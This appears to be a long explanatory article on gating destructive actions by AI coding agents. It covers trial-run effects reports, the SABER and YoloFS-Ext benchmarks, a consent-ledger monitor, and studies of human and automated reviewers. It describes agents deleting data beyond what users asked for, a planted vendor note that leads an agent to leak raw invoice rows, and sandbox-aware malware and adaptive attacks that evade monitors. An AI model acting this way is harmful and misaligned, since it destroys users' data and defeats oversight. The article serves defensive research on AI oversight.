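1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access.
2. It runs the command in the container under `strace`, a tool that records a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
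3. Software condenses this record into an effects report. The report covers lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files it includes the lines that changed.
4. An automated approver, in this case an AI model, reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

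The summary makes the evidence short enough to use. On one benchmark, the median summary was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. The summary also shows whether the command finished and how many events it leaves out. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and copying and tracing added about half a second to each allowed command.

In one test, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which was supposed to update a database but also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode, a built-in approver that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, let the command run. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its approver blocked the command because of the apparent data loss. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

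### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks in which an agent works in a realistic project folder. Some projects contain malicious instructions, some offer a dangerous shortcut, and others contain a warning that the user's request is unsafe, such as a sign that a database is in production. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and their effects for harm. An AI judge can add violations that the rules missed but can't overturn the ones they found.

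In the original tests of 13 models, the rate of harm ranged from 54.7% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1, not counting runs in which the agent failed harmlessly or refused without good reason. Harm was most common in the tasks with warnings, at 82.5% across the models, so putting a warning in a project's files is a weak defence. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, Opus objected only after doing the damage, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

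Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 SABER tasks that needed only shell commands, using a newer agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. They also corrected SABER's harm rules, under which some harmless commands had counted as harmful. For example, searching for a file-transfer program's name had counted as using the program. The corrections lowered every system's harm rate, and Caper's was the lowest both before and after.

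The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, adapts Zhong and colleagues' hidden-damage tasks. It adds a safe twin for each of the 102 tasks on which text-based checkers did badly. The twin has the same request, command and other files, but its tool does only what the user asked, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| Approval method | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
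|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE (mainly fixed rules) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's built-in approver with Caper reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%. This comparison is the most informative because both used the same agent and approver model.

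On SABER, the extra safety reduced the share of tasks the agent safely completed from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper. With Caper, the agent also declined or paused more often before doing harm, so the total share of safe outcomes hardly changed.

The improvement was smaller for the harms that matter most to a deletion gate. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, Caper reduced harm from 27.3% to 14.3%, while auto mode reached 13.0%. In its file-destruction tasks, Caper reduced harm from 14.9% to 10.6%, while CARE reached 8.5%. These gaps between systems amount to one or two tasks, too few to show which is best. Caper had a much clearer advantage in preventing information leaks, reducing harm from 27.2% to 4.3%. One likely reason for the difference is that many deletions are already visible in the command, and the difficult part is judging whether the user wanted them.

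YoloFS did better than the text-based approvers on the hidden-damage tasks but much worse than Caper. The agent undid at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agent had seen the file changes in all of them, so seeing the evidence was not enough to prevent harm. An approver separate from the agent seems to judge better whether to keep the changes.

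However, Wu and colleagues' test left out important parts of YoloFS. It recreated the summaries and undo commands that the agent sees, but not the permission prompts for sensitive files, and it measured harm in the staged files before any user had reviewed them. The 35.3% is therefore how often the agent failed to correct the damage itself. A careful user might have rejected some of those changes before they reached the disk.

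### Predicted and observed effects

In another experiment on YoloFS-Ext, Wu and colleagues varied the evidence they gave the same AI approver, which always had the full conversation. To make the predictions, a model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep.

| Evidence about effects | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
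| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations did, though the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But with predictions, the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, as many as with no evidence about effects. Wu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, since a prediction can't confirm that a command is harmless. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one. The approver also blocked 46.2% of the safe twins whose tool was a single readable script.

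This many false alarms would quickly exhaust a human reviewer's attention. Predictions are better used to choose which commands need a trial run than which to refuse.

Without the changed lines, harm in the overwriting tasks rose from 3 cases to 10, because an overwritten file still exists and the approver saw only that its size had changed. Leaving the lines out made almost no difference to deletions, which are obvious from the report anyway.

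More context didn't always help. When the approver saw the observed effects and the command but not the conversation, it let harm through in 1.0% of tasks and blocked no safe twins. The conversation may have made the damage look like part of the job, as it did in the deployment example. Leaving the conversation out would still be risky in practice, because real users sometimes ask for files to be deleted, whereas in YoloFS-Ext the damage always falls on a file that the request doesn't mention.

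The approver in all these experiments was an AI model, so the results don't measure how well human reviewers would do with the same reports. They do suggest that the approver's ability matters. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model, showing it the observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%, because the model became more willing to approve actions without getting better at spotting dangerous ones.

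There is a little evidence about how people respond to such previews. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes a tool that runs a shell script in a sandbox as the user writes it and shows what each line does to the files. In one example, a script meant to sort photos into folders by year turns the photos into files named after the years, because the folders don't exist. The preview reveals the mistake while the real photos are safe. All seven people in the study found the tool helpful, and participants said it made them feel safer. However, they were writing scripts, not approving an agent's actions, and feeling safer doesn't mean they caught more mistakes.

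### What a trial run cannot show

Caper can restore only the files in its container. If a trial run deletes a cloud volume or sends an email, restoring the container won't undo that. The gate therefore has to stop such requests from leaving the container, but then it can observe only the attempted request and not its effect.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending network traffic to a recording proxy, a program that stores each request without carrying it out and returns a placeholder answer. The placeholder may change what happens next. Suppose a script deletes a volume, waits for the provider to confirm the deletion and then deletes the backups. If the placeholder doesn't look like a confirmation, the script may stop before the proxy can record the request to delete the backups.

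*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) holds the real request instead. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and checks the observed effects against fixed rules. It forwards outgoing requests and keeps file changes only if the rules allow everything seen so far. On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack it could fully trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These figures exclude runs that used databases or background services, because Tether can't follow their internal changes in detail, though it can block access to them entirely. They also exclude attacks that broke none of the rules it could enforce.

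Holding a request gives a reviewer reliable evidence of what the agent is asking for, but not of what the remote service would do in response, such as deleting a volume's backups along with the volume.

For some remote systems, a company can build a separate copy and rehearse the action there. A database change, for example, can run against a restored backup on a test server, as long as that server has no credentials for production. The copy may still behave differently from the original. Hu and colleagues warn that their containers don't fully reproduce production conditions such as cloud permissions, multiple users with different rights, and long-running services.

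Even a local trial shows only one execution. A script that deletes files more than 30 days old may delete different files if it runs tomorrow. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither of Caper's benchmarks included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

When the approver says yes, Caper keeps the result of the trial, so the command never has to run again. This is practical when the decision takes a few seconds, but if a person needs 12 minutes, the agent's container has to stay paused the whole time. The alternative is to discard the trial and rerun the command after approval, but the second run may not do the same thing.

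### The evidence available for the volume deletion

The shop's agent proposes to delete `shop-data` with one request to the provider's API. None of the four methods can simulate the loss of the data itself.

| Source of evidence | What it could show about deleting `shop-data` |
|---|---|
| Saved Terraform plan | That Terraform would destroy one volume, if the shop manages the volume with Terraform |
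| Model's prediction | That `archive-orders` would probably fail, if the model sees the job schedule |
| Staging file system | Nothing, because the volume is on the provider's systems |
| Trial execution without network access | The exact request the agent tried to send |

The trial would add little, because the gate already has the request from the agent's tool call. The provider's documentation and records and the shop's job schedule are more useful for this deletion, and the snapshot already draws on all of them. The expected effects it lists are still predictions, but they rest on documented behaviour and recorded facts, so they need much less guesswork than predicting what an unknown script will do.

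The snapshot's main gap is that nobody has examined the files. If the provider allows it, an engineer could copy the volume and open the copy read-only. The shop's account is at its storage limit, so the 200-gigabyte copy would have to go into another account. This would take time and money, but it would show what the volume contains. If the engineer also tested that the copy restores properly, the shop would have a backup of the volume, which currently has none.

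## How a reviewer decides from the snapshot

The snapshot for `shop-data` expires at 14:17, so the reviewers have about 15 minutes to decide whether one exact action should run. They don't have to solve the whole staging problem in that time. The same six questions work for almost any destructive action.

1. **What exactly will happen?** The reviewer should be able to restate the action in a sentence, including its target and side effects. If they can only restate a goal, such as "free up space", the request isn't ready for a decision.
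2. **Did anyone ask for it?** People rarely spell out every step of a job, so a legitimate action may not appear in the instruction. What matters is whether the person who gave the instruction would expect this step. A reviewer who can't tell should ask them.
3. **Is the target right?** The identifier, environment and owner should fit the instruction.
4. **Do the facts support it?** They should fit the agent's explanation and rule out the most likely ways it could be wrong.
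5. **Can anyone undo it?** The answer should cover who could do so, how long they would have, and whether anyone would notice the damage in time.
6. **What happens if the answer is no?** Refusing can be costly too, for example when a full disk is about to stop a live server.

A bad answer to any of the first three questions is usually enough reason to refuse. The last two determine how much doubt about the facts a reviewer can accept. If a deletion is permanent and refusing it would delay the work by an hour, modest doubt is enough reason to refuse. If the provider can undo the action for two days and refusing would prolong an outage, a reviewer can reasonably approve with some doubts left.

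The fourth question takes the most work, because many checks give the same result whether or not the agent is mistaken. For example, the shop's agent would have found no staging server using `shop-data` whether the volume was an abandoned test volume or a live production one. The date of the last write distinguishes the two, because an abandoned volume would have no recent writes.

People also run checks that can't reveal the error, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me*. The researchers gave 36 people six Python programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Those who missed it often ran generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. They averaged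 5.8 minutes on the task, compared with 10.8 minutes for those who fixed it, though making the fix may account for part of the difference.

### Approve, decline, ask or send back

Products differ in the answers they accept from a reviewer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions offers only "allow" or "deny". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action, and Microsoft's Agent Framework lets reviewers attach comments or changes. Users seem to want more than two choices. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), four of the 12 participants using Magentic-UI wanted to suggest an alternative when the prototype asked for approval.

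Four answers cover most cases:

| Answer | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | All six questions have satisfactory answers | The gate prepares to run this exact action |
| Decline | The action is wrong or too risky | Nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason |
| Ask for more evidence | A specific missing fact could change the decision | The gate collects the fact and freezes a new snapshot |
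| Send back for a narrower action | The goal is sound but the action goes too far | The agent prepares a new proposal without running it |

Nothing runs after any of the last three, so a gate can treat each as a refusal with its own reason. Elastic recommends a form with one required decision and optional notes. It argues that if reviewers have to type in the target or parameters, the proposal wasn't specific enough. Elastic also suggests a shared inbox that shows each pending request's age, owner, severity and target, because paused requests otherwise pile up unseen. A request that nobody answers in time should fail.

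Any edit creates a new proposal that needs its own approval. If a reviewer changes the volume to be deleted from `vol-48213` to `vol-48231`, the owner, last write and backup status in the snapshot still describe the first volume, and nobody has seen evidence about the second. Even a change that looks safer, such as keeping the backups, alters the effects and may free less space. *HGC* (2026), a design for controlling agents from different providers, therefore requires the approval preview to stay tied to the exact version that will run.

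A conditional approval, such as "Yes, but keep the backups", is also a refusal of the action as proposed, even if the reviewer clicked "Approve" and put the condition in the notes. A reviewer who rewrites the action in effect becomes its requester, so someone else should approve the new version.

Asking for more evidence is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. But a reviewer who doesn't understand the request should always ask. Google says code reviewers must likewise understand a change and its implications or ask the author to explain them, and warns that review can otherwise turn into rubber-stamping.

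A reviewer who refuses an action should tell the agent why. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives the reviewer's reasons in a structured message that it can pass on to the user. The agent can also do other work while it waits, so one slow decision doesn't hold up the whole job. In UT Austin's lecture, a blocked action returns the reason along with the observed state and a proposed next action, which the system has prepared but not run.

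A reviewer's refusal has to block the action's effect as well as the method the agent proposed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a design that bars an agent from getting around a denial through another tool or another agent. Its automated tests check that the system stops before any effect occurs and behaves correctly after both a simulated approval and a simulated rejection. Teams should test rejection as carefully as approval, because a gate that runs the action after either answer would appear to work until a reviewer refused.

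### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Some requests look harmless on their own but do harm in combination with earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note cause the agent to fill `report.csv` with raw rows from the invoices. The agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

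Deletions can combine in a similar way. For example, an agent might delete a backup because the original still exists, and later ask to delete the original because its notes list a backup. Each request would make sense to a reviewer who saw only the agent's reason for it.

Hossain and colleagues' answer is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that draws on a separate monitor. The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also tracks which data each file came from. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the origins of everything the agent used to make it:

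*L*(*new file*) ⊇ *L*(*input 1*) ∪ *L*(*input 2*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*input k*)

Here *L* is the set of a file's origins, and the formula means that a new file's set includes at least the origins of all its inputs. If `report.csv` comes from a table of raw invoices and a list of suppliers, it inherits the origins of both, and so does any copy of it. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything sensitive. Genuine summary totals also come from raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as which inputs it used.

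Before the action runs, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original restriction. It returns "unknown" if the record of origins is incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. Like the "indeterminate" result in EffectMatch, "unknown" keeps missing evidence from counting as proof either way.

The reviewer doesn't see this result. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and a single statement of the combined effect, with links to the recorded events behind it. In the example, the statement says that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then judges whether that effect breaks the restriction.

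To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's restriction. The plainest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact parameters. The third, a log, also showed the user's restriction and all earlier events in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

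| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from the log to the ledger, may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The adjusted rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The gain in comprehension is also uncertain. The evidence that the ledger saved time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of about five seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

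The ledger didn't help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such unsafe actions with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest adding a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The volunteers had nothing at stake, and half of the requests they saw were violations, whereas a professional reviewer may see one only rarely. When violations are rare, refusals of safe actions matter more. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are wrong and the study's rates still apply. Reviewers using the ledger would stop about four of the five and refuse about 141 correct requests. With the short description, they would stop about two and refuse about 83 correct requests. The ledger is still better if a missed error does serious damage and a wrongly refused request is easy to explain and resubmit.

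The study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In practice, the monitor has to find the consequences itself, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately. Of 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It flagged 38 of 40 violations visible in the action itself, but only 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. The number flagged in this second group fell to 60 under attacks adapted to the monitor and to 51 when part of the event record was missing.

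Even so, the monitor prevented a lot of harm without any human reviewer. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of attacked runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small open-weight agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues conclude that software should handle the clear cases and people are most useful where the monitor is uncertain. For a permanent deletion, though, sending an "unknown" to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can find the missing fact.

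### When a good summary makes people too sure

A clear summary can make a reviewer confident in a wrong decision. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge answers that Magentic-UI had found on the web. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a wrong step, as when the shop's agent looked for unused volumes but checked only staging.

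The researchers then combined the most promising features into one interface and compared it with the ordinary one in a study of 12 other people. Average accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. Participants recognised wrong answers faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds rather than 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

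Part of the reason may be that the researchers based the summaries on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The ledger's statements came from recorded events, and volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. However, the ledger's statements were all correct. Hossain and colleagues say a necessary next study is to test whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

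A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review was careful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. An approval form could therefore ask which fact the reviewer based the decision on instead of how sure the reviewer is. A second person could then check the stated fact, such as "no writes since 8 October".

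### Who should review

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four things people need to oversee an agent effectively: knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it does, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Users without the authority or resources to supervise an agent risk becoming "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures they could not have prevented. An approval gate therefore needs a reviewer who knows what the data are for and is allowed to refuse the action without a manager's permission.

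A reviewer's knowledge of the subject probably matters more than their experience with agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers), but it still makes sense to send the request for `shop-data` to someone from the orders team rather than to whoever uses agents most.

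The person who requested the work shouldn't approve it alone. The shop's engineer wants staging to work again and may share the agent's belief that the volume is left over from a test. Also, if one account can both request and approve a deletion, so can anyone who takes over that account. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) therefore requires that the credentials an agent uses are never enough to approve a high-risk change. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends separating duties to make it harder for one person to abuse their privileges without an accomplice (quoted in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*).

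GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes an optional setting that stops the person who started a software deployment from approving it. A team can list up to six reviewers, but only one has to approve, so listing two doesn't create a two-person rule.

The meaning of "two approvers" also varies. North Pole Security's product requires at least two but automatically counts the requester as the first, so if an agent submits the request, only one person might look at the evidence. The shop's policy should state that approval requires two people, not counting the agent or the engineer who gave it the job.

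### When a second person helps

Two-person review has a clear security benefit. *Multi-party Approval*, from the cloud data platform company Snowflake, explains that an attacker who wants to destroy a customer's data would have to take over several administrators' accounts instead of one. It also says that a second approver helps catch mistakes, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite a 2020 review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. Of the three good-quality studies in that review, one found a significant benefit, one found none and one measured only how often nurses did the check. In observational studies, nurses carried out the required double-check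 for between about half and nearly all doses. Even when they do it, each nurse may rely on the other, the second may just confirm what the first says, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

A second person didn't help in an older experiment either, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students monitored a simulated flight, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, with a computer aid that gave six wrong instructions. Participants followed 3.25 of them on average, even though accurate instruments on the same screen showed the errors. Neither a second person nor an on-screen reminder to verify reduced this number. Teaching students about the tendency to over-rely on such aids lowered it from 3.84 to 2.59. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training cannot prevent this bias in individuals or teams.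 This is compatible with Skitka's result if training reduces the bias without removing it.

The second student in each pair watched the same screen while solving arithmetic problems, so the review was hardly independent. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors the first missed, 18% get past both. With the illustrative figures used earlier for the expected-loss rule, a second review is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds about $30,000 in the first case and about $240,000 in the second.

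A gate can make the two reviews more independent by hiding each reviewer's answer until both have decided. Choosing reviewers who know different things also helps. Someone from the orders team may know that the company still needs the data, while an infrastructure engineer may notice that the provider deletes backups along with the volume. Both should still answer all six questions, or each may assume the other has checked the backup.

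Two approvers are worth the effort when the possible loss is large and irreversible. One is usually enough when the provider can undo the deletion or a team can easily recreate the contents. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces another part of NIST's guidance, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of a two-person rule where public safety depends on an immediate response. A company that faces such emergencies needs to agree on an override procedure in advance.

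### Refusing the deletion of `shop-data`

The gate sends the snapshot to the infrastructure engineer on call and to a member of the orders team. Neither of them gave the agent its task, and neither can see the other's answer.

The on-call engineer can say exactly what would happen, but the answer to the second question counts against the deletion. The engineer who started the job asked for a fix to staging, and few people would expect that to include deleting production data. The evidence in the snapshot on the next three questions also counts against it. Refusing leaves staging blocked for a while, but customers won't notice.

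The engineer considers asking someone to copy the volume and look inside. That would take hours, and no likely finding would justify deleting the volume today, so at 14:08 the engineer declines to approve the deletion, which is enough to stop it. The member of the orders team also declines, adding that `archive-orders` stores old orders on the volume and that they don't know of another copy.

The gate returns this reason to the agent: "Production volume, written to every night, no known backup. Do not delete, empty or detach it. Look for space in staging." It also holds any further request that would remove data from `vol-48213`, whichever tool the agent uses. The review showed that the volume may have no backup, so the orders team starts arranging one.

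The agent now uses its read-only token to list the staging volumes. It finds `build-cache-old`, an 80-gigabyte volume of temporary files that the staging build job created, and proposes to delete it. This is a new action, so the gate looks up the facts again and freezes a new snapshot at 14:24. The build job can recreate the files, so the shop's policy requires only one approver.

| Question | `shop-data` | `build-cache-old` |
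|---|---|---|
| What exactly will happen? | The provider deletes 200 gigabytes of production data | The provider deletes 80 gigabytes of temporary build files |
| Did anyone ask for it? | No, and the engineer wouldn't expect it | Not by name, but it is an ordinary way to free space in staging |
| Is the target right? | No, it belongs to production | Yes, it belongs to staging |
| Do the facts support it? | No, a production server writes to it every night | Yes, the last write was on 8 October and no production server has ever used it |
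| Can anyone undo it? | No, and there is no known backup | No, but the build job can recreate the files in about 40 minutes |
| What happens if the answer is no? | Staging stays blocked until someone frees space another way | Staging stays blocked unless the shop pays for more storage |
| Decision | Declined | Approved by one person |

Paying for more storage would avoid a deletion, and it would be the better choice if anyone were unsure about the build files. But the on-call engineer sees no reason to pay every month to keep files the shop can recreate. Deleting this one volume frees enough space for the next release, which needs 12 gigabytes. At 14:31 the engineer approves the deletion of `build-cache-old`, but the gate hasn't run it yet, and the build job could still start using the volume again.

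## How often reviewers catch dangerous actions

The on-call engineer refused to delete `shop-data` after reading a snapshot that showed nightly writes from production. Most people who approve agents' actions see only the text of a command, and some answer dozens of prompts a day. Anthropic has tested how often they notice a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command in a session

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode an AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

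Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
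| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. (Anthropic gives the overall results and the 800 and 6. The other figures follow by subtraction.)

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but unless the study chose the moment of the swap at random, the late cases may include a larger share of careless testers, because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

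Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the study's conditions probably lowered the testers' score. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so a destructive command couldn't harm anything they cared about. Each prompt also interrupted their coding.

The testers saw a prompt but no evidence snapshot. Better evidence might have helped some of them, but the commands were clearly dangerous as written, so inattention more likely explains most of the misses, and a snapshot doesn't help reviewers who don't read it.

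Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the catch rate is hard to interpret. A person who refuses 5% of all prompts at random will also catch about 5% of the dangerous ones. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, those who had already answered 50 prompts were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

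### Why the ledger study gave much higher rates

In Hossain and colleagues' test of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe actions with the plainest interface and 76% with the ledger. These rates can't be compared with the 13.6% because the two studies differed in almost every condition that affects a catch rate.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Ledger study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid professional testers | 80 unpaid volunteers |
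| Their task | Coding, with prompts interrupting it | Reviewing an agent's requests |
| Dangerous requests | One per session | Six of 12 |
| Evidence on screen | A permission prompt | From a short description to the linked history of the action |
| Kind of danger | A clearly dangerous command | A breach of the user's restriction, often visible only from earlier steps |

How often reviewers catch dangerous actions may depend most on what share of requests are dangerous. Research on visual search has repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains part of the effect: when targets are rare, people decide sooner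 that nothing is there, and both their correct detections and their false alarms fall.

The ledger's users missed 24% of unsafe actions when half of all requests were unsafe. If that rate also quadrupled, they would miss 96%. Approving a deletion differs from searching an X-ray image, so the real effect could be much smaller, but a company shouldn't expect its reviewers to catch 76% of unsafe actions when only one request in 200 is unsafe.

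### What approval rates say about fatigue

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. In an earlier article, the company put the figure at 93%. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

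OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated approver called Auto-review, which isn't subject to fatigue. It approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than judgments that the plan is dangerous, since the option for declining reads "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Still, users evidently engage with some approval requests. A plan is a single, substantial decision that comes at a natural pause, and a request to delete a volume, with its evidence attached, could be more like a plan than like one in a long series of shell commands.

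The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

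In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 users reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but the same habit contributed to many of the file-damage incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies four steps to each action:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python command.
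2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, with a few exceptions.
3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

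The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or most tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. The second checks only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

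| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The cases also exclude actions that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

The second stage spares users many interruptions but lets through more dangerous actions. A gate for destructive actions could reasonably skip it and send everything the first stage flags to a person. If the 8.5% rate held for the 400 irreversible actions a day in the earlier example of 50 agents, people would review about 34 harmless requests a day, plus the dangerous ones.

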